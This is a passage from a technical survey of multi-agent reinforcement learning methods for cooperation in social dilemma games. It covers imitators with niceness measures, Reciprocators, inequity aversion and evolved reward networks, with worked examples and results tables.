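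The improved version depended on the researchers telling its agents who was cooperating. When the agents were told, a player gained 14.5 per 100 steps by cooperating with them. When they had to work it out from what they saw, the player lost 16.0 by cooperating, close to the 17.8 it would lose among unconditional cooperators. The agents still helped one another, but they no longer gave anyone a selfish reason to cooperate. The method also needs separate policies for different combinations of players to help, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with group size.

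Punishing only one agent is harder in Harvest and Cleanup, where all the agents share the same apples. An agent that responds to one greedy neighbour by picking more apples also leaves fewer for the neighbours who were limiting their own picking.

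## Can an agent learn which behaviour to return in kind?

Eccles and colleagues put one selfish agent in a group whose other members match how helpful or harmful it is. In Harvest, if the selfish agent strips the apple patches, the others do too, and the whole group soon runs out of apples. In Cleanup, if it cleans the river, the others join in and more apples grow. The selfish agent therefore has a reason to behave well, although it learns only from its own reward.

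The other agents need some way to measure helpfulness. Eccles and colleagues tried a measure they wrote by hand for each game and another that the agents learned.

### Innovators and imitators

They call the selfish agent an innovator and the agents that match it imitators. Both kinds use the same reinforcement learning algorithm and the same network design. An imitator also receives an intrinsic reward, which is a reward that the designer adds to the one from the game:

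r_int = −(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

N stands for niceness, a score for how much an agent's recent actions have helped or harmed others. The intrinsic reward is zero when the imitator's score equals the innovator's and negative when they differ, so an imitator loses reward by being either nastier or nicer than the innovator. In a group with four imitators, each compares its own score with the innovator's.

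Every action has a score n, and N adds up these scores with less weight on older actions:

N = n_t + γn_{t−1} + γ²n_{t−2} + …

Here γ sets how slowly past actions lose weight for the imitator, and it is separate from the discount factor for future rewards. Eccles and colleagues used 0.95 throughout, so an action loses half its weight in about 14 steps. A larger γ would make imitators slower to forgive.

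The hand-coded measure scores single actions as follows:

- Coins: −1 for taking a coin of the other player's colour, and 0 for anything else.
- Cleanup: 1 for removing waste from the river, and 0 for anything else.
- Harvest: for each apple eaten, the number of apples close to it, up to 3. Older scores fade with each apple eaten and not with each step.

The Harvest measure is rough because an agent that eats nothing scores no better than one that eats isolated apples, even though eating nothing helps the patch more.

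In Coins, the rule produces something like tit for tat. Suppose neither player has taken one of the other's coins for a long time, and then the innovator takes one of the imitator's. Some steps later, the imitator can take one of the innovator's coins. The table gives the imitator's penalty, (N_imitator − N_innovator)², for leaving the coin and for taking it.

| Steps since the innovator's offence | Innovator's niceness | Penalty for leaving the coin | Penalty for taking it |
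|---|---|---|---|
| No offence | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.95 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.60 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 20 | −0.36 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 50 | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

For the first 13 steps, the imitator receives a smaller penalty if it retaliates by taking the innovator's coin. After that, it does better by leaving the coin alone. If the innovator has done nothing wrong, taking its coin brings the full penalty.

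The imitator also gains 1 from the game for any coin it takes, so the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh this temptation. Eccles and colleagues rescaled the penalty and tuned its weight separately for each game. The hand-coded version of Harvest used a weight of 3, while every other version used 0.1 or less. (Their printed formula divides the penalty by its own mean, which would turn it into a bonus, so they presumably meant its mean size.)

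The imitators have to respond within an episode. If they changed only gradually, over many episodes, the innovator's return in any one episode would hardly depend on how it had treated them, so it could not learn from their response. Eccles and colleagues also wanted imitators that did not start training by behaving badly, because the innovator might then never discover that cooperation increases its return.

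### Learning what counts as nice

To write a measure by hand, someone must already know what cooperation looks like in the game. The alternative is a *niceness network*, which learns how the innovator's actions affect the imitator. It makes two estimates of the imitator's future return. V(s) is the estimate given the innovator's state s, and Q(s, a) is the estimate given both that state and the innovator's action a. The niceness of the action is the difference:

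n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

For example, suppose the innovator is next to one of the imitator's coins, and in that position it takes the coin half the time. If it takes the coin, the imitator loses 2 points of reward. If nothing else affects the imitator's reward, V is −1, so taking the coin has a niceness of −2 − (−1) = −1, and leaving it has a niceness of 0 − (−1) = 1.

The network learns from the innovator's states and actions and the imitator's own rewards, so the imitator never needs to see the innovator's rewards. To score its own behaviour, the imitator feeds its own states and actions into the same network. This estimates how the same behaviour by the innovator would affect the imitator. The method works only if both agents have the same actions, observations and payoffs. Even in Coins, Eccles and colleagues had to swap the colours in the innovator's view so that both agents saw their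 own coins in the same colour.

Morri and colleagues rely on a similar exchange of positions, but an imitator has a single policy and an altered reward.

The network also learns little about actions the innovator rarely takes, so its scores for the imitator's own actions become unreliable if the imitator begins to behave very differently from the innovator. Eccles and colleagues therefore added a policy-imitation term. The imitator estimates the innovator's policy and is penalised for actions the innovator would be very unlikely to choose.

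In a test on 100 episodes of Coins, a trained network gave an average score of −0.35 for taking the other player's coin, −0.004 for taking one's own coin and 0.007 for actions that picked up nothing. It also scored steps towards the other player's coin lower than steps away from it. The network had learned which actions did harm without being told what the colours meant.

The score of −0.35 is much smaller than the actual loss of 2, probably because V already accounts for harm that the innovator is likely to do. This means the measure could rate a fully predictable defector as neutral. If the innovator in the example above *always* took the coin, V would be −2 and taking the coin would have a niceness of zero. The hand-coded measure has no such baseline, so a steady defector still gets a bad score.

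### Results in Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

In Coins, one innovator trained with one imitator. With either measure, the pair earned more than two selfish agents and took a larger share of coins of their own colours. The imitator's pattern of collecting coins stayed close to the innovator's, and both became more cooperative as training went on.

Cleanup and Harvest each had one innovator and four imitators. In Cleanup, these groups collected far more apples and cleaned far more than groups of selfish agents. The learned measure came close to the hand-coded one, although the imitators had to learn during training that cleaning helped. In a typical episode, the innovator occasionally went to the river to clean, and several imitators followed and cleaned too.

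In Harvest, groups with imitators at first depleted the apples, as selfish groups do. Selfish groups stayed at a sustainability of 0.1, far below the 0.5 that even picking would give, but groups with imitators recovered, and their sustainability and collective return both rose. They recovered faster and more fully with the hand-coded measure. With the learned measure, the trained agents still came fairly close to exhausting the apples. Eccles and colleagues suggest that scarcity helps the network because each agent's choices then have a larger effect on the others.

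*The Imitation Game* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same experiments, reports that all the agents in these groups did better than selfish agents in the same games, so the imitators did not simply sacrifice themselves for the innovator.

To test whether the imitators were responding to the innovator, Eccles and colleagues trained another network to predict each agent's actions from recordings of Cleanup. They measured influence by the strength of the connection from one agent to another inside this network.

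| Imitators' measure | Innovator on imitator | Imitator on innovator | Imitator on imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hand-coded** | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| **Learned** | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Among selfish agents the figure was 0.27. The hand-coded imitators clearly followed the innovator. The evidence that the learned imitators did so is weaker, since their figure of 0.35 is not far above the selfish agents' figure, although higher than for the other pairs in the same group. Yet the learned version did nearly as well in Cleanup, so either a modest response is enough in that game or this measure does not capture all of the response.

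### Where the method fails

Two tests in Cleanup isolated the parts of the learned version. Imitators with only the policy-imitation term did no better than selfish agents. Copying another agent's general habits doesn't make an imitator respond to what that agent has just done, so the innovator had no reason to change. Imitators with only the niceness reward solved the dilemma with some random seeds but not others. They could drift away from the innovator's policy, which made the network's scores for them unreliable. The niceness reward produces the cooperation, and policy imitation makes it more dependable.

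Eccles and colleagues think approximate Markov tit for tat does better in Coins because it switches between full cooperation and full selfishness, which gives its partner a clearer signal than an imitator's gradual adjustments. They propose matching the highest and lowest recent niceness instead of a total that decays over time, or letting an agent learn what to reciprocate but respond by switching policies.

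They argue that their method has the advantage in more complex games, partly because it doesn't need a single cooperative policy to compare with. Cleanup has no such policy, because the best joint plan has some agents cleaning while others eat. But an imitator whose niceness has to match the innovator's is poorly suited to that division of labour. If the innovator spends an episode cleaning, every imitator has an incentive to clean too, even if the group would do better with more of them eating.

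The cooperation in Cleanup lasted only while the imitators were present. Eccles and colleagues took an innovator that had learned to clean alongside four imitators, filled the game with copies of it, and let them all continue learning. Cleaning and collective reward soon fell as the copies went back to free-riding. The innovator had learned to clean because the imitators made cleaning rewarding, and the new group had no imitators.

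This limits what the main results show. In the five-player games, four of the five agents had a built-in reason to reciprocate. The experiments show that such a majority can change the behaviour of one selfish learner, but not how few imitators would be enough or what would happen with several innovators that behaved differently.

### Reciprocators

In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) proposed a design that tracks how two agents affect each other over time. Their agents, called Reciprocators, earn an intrinsic reward for responding to a partner by affecting it in a similar way to how it affected them.

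The calculation begins with *value influence*, the effect of one agent's action on another agent's expected return:

VI(i → j) = Q_j(s, a) − Q̄_j(s)

Q_j(s, a) is agent j's expected return given what both agents did. Q̄_j(s) is that return averaged over the actions i might have taken under its current policy, with j's action held fixed. The difference Q_j(s, a) − Q̄_j(s) is positive if i did something better for j than it usually does in that situation.

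The Reciprocator adds up these effects in an influence balance, B:

B_t = B_{t−1} + VI(partner → self) − VI(self → partner)

A positive balance means that the partner has helped the Reciprocator more than the Reciprocator has helped it. The reciprocal reward is

r_t = B_{t−1} × VI(self → partner)

The product is positive when both factors have the same sign, so the agent gains by helping a partner that has helped it and by harming one that has harmed it. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with the social influence reward, which an agent receives for changing what others do, whether or not the change helps anyone.

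Suppose the partner has just lowered the Reciprocator's expected return by 2, and the partner's later actions don't affect that return. At each step, the Reciprocator can raise or lower the partner's expected return by 1.

| Step | Balance before | Effect on the partner | Reciprocal reward | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
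| 4 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |

Helping the partner in step 1 would have reduced the Reciprocator's reward by 2. After two steps of retaliation, the two agents are even, so further harm earns nothing. In step 3 the Reciprocator harms the partner again, which leaves it in the partner's debt, and in step 4 it earns a reward for helping. An agent could exploit this by repeating steps 3 and 4 with a neutral partner, earning 1 each time, at least until its estimates adjusted to the pattern.

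Zhou and colleagues took the idea of an account from approximate Markov tit for tat, but that method records how much the partner gained by cheating, whereas the Reciprocator records its own losses. The Reciprocator also learns a single policy from the sum of its ordinary reward and the reciprocal reward, with no separate policy for punishment.

If the averages in the formula followed a partner's latest behaviour too closely, the partner could cheat by becoming more selfish, because its selfishness would soon look normal. The Reciprocator therefore updates the averages only periodically and, in most of the experiments, from several past episodes.

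### How well Reciprocators did

Zhou and colleagues first used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of about −1 per round for steady mutual cooperation and −2 for steady mutual defection. The partners included an ordinary selfish learner (a "naive learner") and three more elaborate methods that account for the other player's learning.

| Partner | Reciprocator's reward | Partner's reward | Naive learner's reward against the same partner |
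|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.98 |
| **LOLA** | −1.05 | −1.08 | −1.52 |
| **M-MAML** | −1.05 | −1.13 | −1.28 |
| **M-FOS** | −1.06 | −0.98 | −1.88 |
| **Reciprocator** | −1.06 | −1.06 | −1.06 |

The Reciprocator came close to full cooperation with every partner. M-FOS, which had reduced a naive learner to a score of −1.88, gained only a small advantage over the Reciprocator.

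The researchers calculated the expected payoffs exactly in these games. When the agents learned from sampled games, the Reciprocator still taught a naive learner to cooperate, but its own cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Zhou and colleagues attribute the cycles to the baseline. As the partner settles into cooperating, its actions become predictable and their measured influence shrinks to zero. The reciprocal reward fades, and the Reciprocator starts to exploit the partner for ordinary reward. The reciprocal reward then turns negative, the partner defects more often, and the Reciprocator returns to cooperation. The niceness network has the same kind of baseline, so imitators could in principle also stop responding to steady kindness.

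In Coins, a naive learner paired with a Reciprocator came to prefer coins of its own colour, and both players earned positive rewards. The total number of coins the learner collected hardly changed. M-FOS instead mostly kept the learner from collecting coins by getting to them first. Two Reciprocators together earned about 8 per 32 steps. Zhou and colleagues compare this with about 2 in an earlier paper on a version of LOLA that has to estimate its partner's policy.

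They acknowledge the objection that the game is no longer the same dilemma when both players have the reciprocal reward. They reply that the term rewards reciprocity rather than cooperation as such. The formula supports this, since it rewards returning harm as much as returning help of the same size.

Coins is also a fairly easy test of memory, because the positions of the players and coins often reveal what the players have been doing. Zhou and colleagues did not test longer games that depend more on memory, and they chose the weight of the reciprocal reward by hand.

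### What each design takes for granted

| | Imitators with a niceness network | Reciprocators |
|---|---|---|
| **Information about the partner** | States and actions | States, actions and rewards |
| **Estimate of one's own effect on the partner** | From the network trained on the partner's behaviour | From the partner's rewards |
| **Intrinsic reward** | For being as nice as the partner | For paying back help or harm |
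| **How old harm stops counting** | It fades with time | The agent pays it back |
| **Games in the original tests** | Coins, Cleanup, Harvest | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins |
| **Largest group tested** | Five | Two |

The imitators don't need access to the partner's rewards, but their method assumes that both agents are in the same position. A Reciprocator estimates each agent's effect on the other separately, so its formula doesn't require identical payoffs, though both of its test games were symmetric.

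Both designs also depend on a partner that is still learning. The innovator and the naive learner became cooperative because they learned that selfishness brought worse returns. A partner with a fixed selfish policy would stay selfish despite the retaliation.

### Later tests and a newer approach

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) independently tested the Reciprocator in tournaments against other learning methods. Before entering it, they checked whether it could make a naive learner cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent built from the published formula failed with all eight random seeds, while one built from the code that Zhou and colleagues had released succeeded with all eight. The formula alone is therefore not enough to reproduce the behaviour in the original paper.

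Lee and colleagues entered the version based on the released code. In the table, the tournament score is the average reward per round, or per step in Coins, against the other methods. The last column shows how well two Reciprocators did together, on a scale from 0 (the worst method in the tournament) to 1 (the best).

| Game | Tournament score | Rank | With another Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
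| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 1.64 | 7th of 9 | 0.62 |
| **Chicken** | 1.56 | 1st of 7 | 0.80 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 2.76 | 7th of 7 | 0.00 |
| **Coins** | −0.56 | 5th of 5 | 0.95 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation paid each player 3, all eight opponents earned more than the Reciprocator when they played it. M-FOS earned 2.61 to its 1.55. Even the naive learner earned 1.93 to its 1.08, and the two players' joint reward of about 3 was half what full cooperation would have given them. Zhou and colleagues had reported near-equal results. Their payoffs and training procedure were different, so the new figures don't refute theirs, but they suggest that the Reciprocator's resistance to exploitation depends heavily on the conditions.

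The Reciprocator's first place in Chicken is less impressive than it sounds. In this game, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves while the other goes straight gets 1, and both get 0 if they crash. The Reciprocator earned 0.82 against M-FOS, which earned 3.23, so it must have swerved most of the time. Several rivals refused to swerve and lost more by crashing.

The Coins result is weak evidence about the method. Each pairing lasted 16 episodes, while in the original experiments the Reciprocator's effect appeared only after about 25. Lee and colleagues' preliminary check was also inconclusive in this game, because a pair of naive learners passed it without a Reciprocator in one of two control runs.

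The Reciprocator also had unusual advantages in the three simpler games. It received the opponent's current policy and payoffs, and it could play 2,048 unscored practice matches against that policy before each update. Several of the methods that beat it in the Prisoner's Dilemma used only what they observed during play.

Another recent method trains an agent without a reward for reciprocating. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which a donor chooses how much to give a recipient, who then rates the donor. Giving lowers the donor's own payoff, but later partners see the rating when they decide how generous to be. The learning agent uses only public information to model how the others give and rate. It then uses these models to calculate how changing its own giving would alter its ratings, then the donations it receives, and finally its return.

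With this method, an agent reached 99% of the reward that full cooperation would bring, and it learned to adjust both its gifts and its ratings to the situation. Four standard alternatives, including one that adjusts rewards according to reputation, learned to act the same way in every situation. But the other players followed fixed rules that already rewarded a good reputation. The agent therefore had to learn how to do well in a population that practised reciprocity, which is easier than getting selfish learners to start reciprocating.

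## Does penalising unequal rewards make agents cooperate?

An inequity-averse agent loses reward when it earns more or less than the others, whoever caused the gap, whereas Imitators and Reciprocators respond to how a partner treats them. Economists developed the idea of inequity aversion to explain how people behave in laboratory games, and machine-learning researchers later built it into agents that play Cleanup and Harvest.

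### The Fehr–Schmidt utility function

The standard formula for penalising unequal rewards comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), who wanted to explain in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* why people cooperate in some experiments and not in others. In a public goods experiment, each player can keep some money or pay it into a pool that benefits everyone. Across the studies they collected, 73% of players paid in nothing in the final round. But in an experiment by Fehr and Simon Gächter where players could pay to punish one another, about 80% paid in everything. If all players were purely selfish, none would spend money on punishment, so the option should have made no difference.

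Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes. If n players receive payoffs x₁, …, xₙ, the utility of player i is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − (αᵢ / (n − 1)) Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − (βᵢ / (n − 1)) Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where j runs over all the other players. The α term is the penalty for being behind (disadvantageous inequity aversion, or loosely envy), and the β term is the penalty for being ahead (advantageous inequity aversion, or guilt). Dividing by n − 1 stops the penalties from growing with the size of the group. Each player compares only itself with the others and ignores inequality between two other people.

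The weights determine how much money a player would give up to reduce inequality. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead of a single partner is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the partner. With β = 1, the player would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce the lead. Fehr and Schmidt thought this implausible and assumed β is below 1. They also assumed α is at least as large as β, because people tend to mind being behind more than being ahead. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 would give up a dollar to reduce a richer partner's payoff by $1.25.

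With two players, the formula can be rearranged:

- Player i is ahead: Uᵢ = (1 − β)xᵢ + βxⱼ
- Player i is behind: Uᵢ = (1 + α)xᵢ − αxⱼ

A guilty player who is ahead gains when the partner does better, as an altruist would, while an envious player who is behind gains when the partner does worse.

### Guilt and envy in the Prisoner's Dilemma

With the payoffs used earlier, a player's utility in the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes:

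| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | −4α |
| **Defect** | 4 − 4β | 1 |

A player who exploits a cooperator gets 4 points and a lead of 4, which is worth 4 − 4β. When β exceeds 1/4, this is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so neither player gains by switching to defection. But mutual defection is also stable, because a player who cooperates alone gets nothing and falls 4 points behind, which is worth −4α, while defecting is worth 1.

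Guilt makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, and envy makes cooperating riskier. For a player with guilt β = 0.6 and envy α = 1, cooperating is the better choice only if the partner is more than 78% likely to cooperate. With α = 4, the threshold rises to 92%.

Both players also need enough guilt, measured by β. A player with β below 1/4 does better by defecting whatever the partner does, and a partner who knows this will defect too. Fehr and Schmidt suggested a rough distribution of preferences, chosen to fit people's behaviour in a bargaining game, in which 40% of people have β = 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or less. On those figures, only 16% of random pairs would be two people who strictly prefer cooperating with a cooperator.

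Cooperation is more likely if one player moves first and the other sees the move. A second player with β above 1/4 responds to cooperation with cooperation, because 3 is more than 4 − 4β, and to defection with defection, because 1 is more than −4α. This looks like tit for tat, although the player is only comparing payoffs. Even a selfish first player should then cooperate, since cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1.

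Envy can support cooperation when players can punish each other. Without punishment, a few free riders can end cooperation, because contributors dislike falling behind them. An envious contributor who can punish may pay a little to reduce a free rider's lead, and that threat may be enough to make selfish players contribute. Fehr and Schmidt prove that a single enforcer can be enough. In a game with four players, where each dollar in the pool returns 40 cents to every player and it costs 20 cents to reduce another player's payoff by a dollar, one player with envy α above 1.5 and guilt β of at least 0.6 can keep three selfish players contributing everything. The enforcer needs guilt as well as envy, because otherwise it would prefer to free-ride too. Everyone contributing nothing can still be a stable outcome, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

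### Learning to divide a fixed sum

De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, put the Fehr–Schmidt formula into simple learning agents. One of their tests was the Ultimatum Game, in which the first agent proposes how to divide 100 units and the second accepts or rejects. If it rejects, neither gets anything. The first agent learned what to demand over 10,000 rounds. The second followed a fixed rule of rejecting any division that gave it negative utility. With α = 0.6, it rejected any share below α/(1 + 2α), or about 27%.

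| Guilt weight (β) | Can the second agent reject? | First agent's share | Second agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 72.3 | 27.7 |
| 0.7 | No | 50.1 | 49.9 |

These are averages over 1,000 runs. With mild guilt and no threat of rejection, the first agent took everything. Adding the threat led it to offer roughly the least that the second agent would accept. Strong guilt produced an even split without the threat. The threshold for guilt is β = 0.5, because each unit the first agent gives away reduces its reward by 1 and its lead by 2.

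The method also worked with up to 100 agents, though it did not always produce equal shares. When three agents took turns claiming a share and the last received whatever remained, the first two took 41 each and left 18. The last agent would have rejected anything below about 16.

These agents only had to divide a sum that already existed, whereas in Cleanup someone has to do unpaid work before there is anything to share. De Jong and Tuyls (2010) raised another problem in *Human-inspired computational fairness*. Most computational models of fairness assumed that every agent would adopt them, but many real systems are open to agents that are selfish or try to exploit the others.

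### From single payoffs to a stream of rewards

In Cleanup and Harvest, agents collect apples at different moments. If the formula compared rewards one step at a time, an agent would feel guilty about every apple it ate, even if the others had eaten theirs a moment earlier. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. Agent i's total, or trace, is

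eᵢ(t) = γλeᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

where rᵢ(t) is its reward from the game at step t, γ is the discount factor and λ is another setting that controls the fading. The agent learns from the adjusted reward

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − (α / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

The published equation has an indexing error in its last term. The correct version also appears in *Fairness over Equality* (2026), which retested inequity aversion and social value orientation with unequal agents.

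Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. This guilt weight, β, is much smaller than the 1/4 that the Prisoner's Dilemma requires, but the penalty applies at every step until the gap closes. For example, suppose a trace keeps 97.5% of its value each step, and one agent eats an apple while the others eat nothing. Its trace starts at 1 and adds up to 40 over time. Before discounting, the total guilt penalty is 0.05 × 40 = 2, twice the reward for the apple. Such an agent would sometimes do better to leave an apple uneaten even if nobody else got it, which is the kind of waste that Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible in people.

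Envy has an even stronger effect. In a group of five, an agent that falls one apple behind a single neighbour receives a total penalty of 5/4 × 40 = 50 if the gap is left to fade. An agent loses 1 by fining the neighbour but lowers the neighbour's trace by 50, so an envious agent has a strong incentive to impose the fine.

### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which each agent learns a policy and an estimate of its future reward. Copies of each agent played in 24 games at once to speed up learning. Each agent saw only the area around it but also received every player's current trace. Hughes and colleagues compared agents given guilt or envy penalties with ordinary selfish A3C agents, which failed in both games.

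| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilt in all five agents** | Large improvement | Small improvement |
| **Envy** | No improvement | Large improvement, even with one envious agent |

In the successful Cleanup groups, two of the five agents regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. A guilty agent can quickly reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples that let the others catch up. An agent that feels only guilt is also not penalised for being behind, so it can spend its time at the river while others eat. Envy gives agents a reason to fine those who are ahead, but fines do not make cleaning more rewarding.

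Fines work better than guilt in Harvest, where agents have to leave apples unpicked. An agent can be fined just as it is taking too much, so it learns to hold back. Guilt is a less reliable signal because it depends on the exact arrangement of the apples, which changes quickly.

Fines protect the apples, but each one takes 51 points of reward from the group. In a later study of the same game, selfish groups collected about 400 apples per episode, and eight fines would cancel that entire reward. Hughes and colleagues describe the envious groups' cooperation as grossly inefficient, because the agents ate many more apples but lost much of the gain to fines. They note that people in laboratory experiments also lose a great deal through punishment.

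### How many cooperators does each need?

Hughes and colleagues add a rough mathematical argument for why guilt and envy suit different games. It covers only the short term, before the damage from defection appears. Suppose each cooperator earns c, each defector earns a larger amount d, and a share s of a large group cooperates. The average payoff is then d − s(d − c). If a defector feels guilt with weight g about being ahead of the average, its payoff falls to

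d − gs(d − c)

An agent does better by cooperating when gs is greater than 1, where g is the weight on guilt and s is the share of the group already cooperating. With g = 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating. With g below 1, guilt is never enough to make cooperating the better choice.

The requirement is stricter than in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the harm to others comes later. When an agent defects against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defector gains 1 point and the partner immediately loses 3, so the gap between them grows by 4. In the short-term model, the others lose nothing at first, so the gap grows only by what the defector gains.

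For envy, the argument assumes that envious cooperators fine defectors more as they fall further below the average. The gap between the average and a cooperator's payoff is (1 − s)(d − c). Suppose envy and fines together reduce a defector's payoff by k_D times this gap and a cooperator's by k_C times the gap. Cooperation then pays better when

(k_D − k_C)(1 − s) > 1

If the difference between k_D and k_C is 2, cooperation pays better as long as fewer than half the group cooperate. Policing can therefore start cooperation when few agents cooperate, but its effect weakens as cooperation spreads. Guilt can only maintain cooperation that is already common.

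This fits the experiments if, as Hughes and colleagues say, the agents' earliest learned behaviour produces several cooperators in Cleanup but mostly defectors in Harvest. The argument for envy also assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues suggest that avoiding an enforcer may lead an agent to harvest less, and that enforcers avoid fining one another because the target might retaliate. These explanations are plausible, but they don't follow from the model.

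### What happens when the penalty comes late

The penalties might work simply by making defection less profitable overall. They might also make credit assignment easier, because an agent that strips a patch in Harvest can incur a guilt penalty or a fine almost at once, long before the apples run out.

Hughes and colleagues tested whether timing matters by delaying the intrinsic reward. Guilt then no longer raised the collective return in Cleanup, and envy no longer increased the number of apples eaten in Harvest. They conclude that inequity aversion acts as an "early warning system" that ties a harmful action to an immediate penalty, so the agent doesn't have to discover the distant consequences.

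The experiment shows that the penalty must come soon after the action. It can't fully separate the two explanations, because a delay makes any reward harder to learn from, including one that only changes how profitable defection is. In Harvest, a late penalty may also lead an envious agent to fine a neighbour that has since stopped overharvesting.

### Why guilty agents are easy to exploit

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable". The group solved Cleanup only when most or all of its members were guilty agents, much as Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts for games without punishment. A guilty agent incurs no penalty when a selfish neighbour earns more than it does, so, unlike a tit-for-tat agent, it has no reason to fine the neighbour or stop cleaning.

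An envious agent responds to a free rider's earnings, not its actions. In Harvest, it would have the same reason to fine a neighbour that had found a rich patch and picked it carefully as it has to fine a free rider. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their agents, which react to outcomes instead of predictions and may struggle in games with a lot of chance. The own-reward rule had the same trouble in the risky version of Pong.

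Inequity aversion still has practical advantages over the tit-for-tat methods. The designer doesn't need to train separate cooperative and selfish policies or build a model of each partner, which makes larger groups easier to handle. But the designer has to choose α and β and decide how many agents have each preference. The agents also need to know one another's rewards, a requirement that *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* tries to remove.

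### Evolving the preferences

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used an evolutionary process to select the agents' preferences. Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a very small reward network, which turned the reward traces of all five players into an intrinsic reward. The traces kept 97.5% of their value at each step. The policies learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, while the evolutionary process repeatedly copied the more successful networks and made small random changes to their settings.

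The results depended on how the researchers measured success and which agents played together. The agents played in groups of five drawn from a population of 50.

| Reward network | How agents were grouped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | At random | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| **Each agent's own** | At random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| **None** | Cooperators together | No better than without grouping |
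| **Each agent's own** | Cooperators together | Very high return in both games |
| **One shared by the group** | At random | As good as hand-designed inequity aversion |

When each agent had its own reward network, evolution selected networks that helped their agents earn more. With random grouping, a network that made its agent generous mostly benefited other agents, so evolution tended to favour networks that made agents selfish. Grouping cooperators together solved this, but the researchers had to rank the agents by how cooperative they had recently been. In Cleanup, they counted how often each agent cleaned. An agent that meets strangers will rarely have such a reliable measure of how cooperative they are.

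The shared reward network made this ranking unnecessary. All five players in each game received the same network, which evolution selected by the group's total return, while still selecting policies by individual return. The group's total return therefore still influenced training, but only through the slow evolution of the reward network.

Wang and colleagues also found that different preferences worked best in the two games. In Cleanup, a simple network was enough, and they interpret it as rewarding an agent when others receive rewards, which is closer to altruism than to a dislike of inequality. The Harvest network was more complex, with two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents had to avoid overharvesting as well as value others' rewards. The successful Harvest groups fined one another less than groups with individual reward networks did, so they did not depend on heavy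 policing as Hughes and colleagues' envious agents had.

A version that used predictions of each player's future rewards did worse and was less stable, probably because the agents first had to learn to make good predictions. All the versions assumed that agents knew one another's rewards perfectly. A shared network gives every agent the same preferences, so its success doesn't show how such a group would cope with a selfish newcomer.

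Another option is to estimate the weight from human data, as Mehta and Shah (2026) did in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*. Their estimate from 40 people was 1.118, with a standard error of 7.39, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Agents with this weight chose the safe option in a two-player lottery 45.9% of the time, close to the 48.4% for humans, but the task was not a sequential social dilemma and the weight could easily be wrong.

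### Combining altruism with fairness

A dislike of inequality doesn't necessarily make an agent want the group to earn more. Two agents with no apples are perfectly equal, and an agent that is ahead can reduce the gap by giving up apples as well as by helping others get them. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, therefore combined concern for the partner's reward with a preference for equality. For two agents with positive returns x (one's own) and y (the partner's), the utility is

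u = (wx^ρ + (1 − w)y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how selfish the agent is. The other setting, ρ, controls fairness. When ρ = 1, the utility is a plain weighted average and inequality doesn't matter. As ρ falls, the agent cares more about whichever return is lower. (The paper describes ρ = 0 as indifference to inequality, but in the formula this happens at ρ = 1.)

In their main Cleanup experiment, Wei and colleagues used w = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. The table shows the effect of the fairness setting when two agents have 20 apples between them.

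| Own return | Partner's return | Altruism only (ρ = 1) | Altruism and fairness (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 20 | 14 | 3.4 |

With altruism alone, the agent would rather give its partner everything than share equally, but with the fairness setting it prefers the equal split by a wide margin.

Wei and colleagues applied this formula to the agents' returns from each step onward, so that an action's later effects on both agents would count. In experiments with pairs of agents, they compared the method with inequity aversion, shared group reward and purely selfish reward. In the "hard" version of Cleanup, attempts to clean failed half the time.

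| Method | Runs in which both agents cleaned, hard Cleanup | Collective reward per step, hard Cleanup | Collective reward per step, Harvest |
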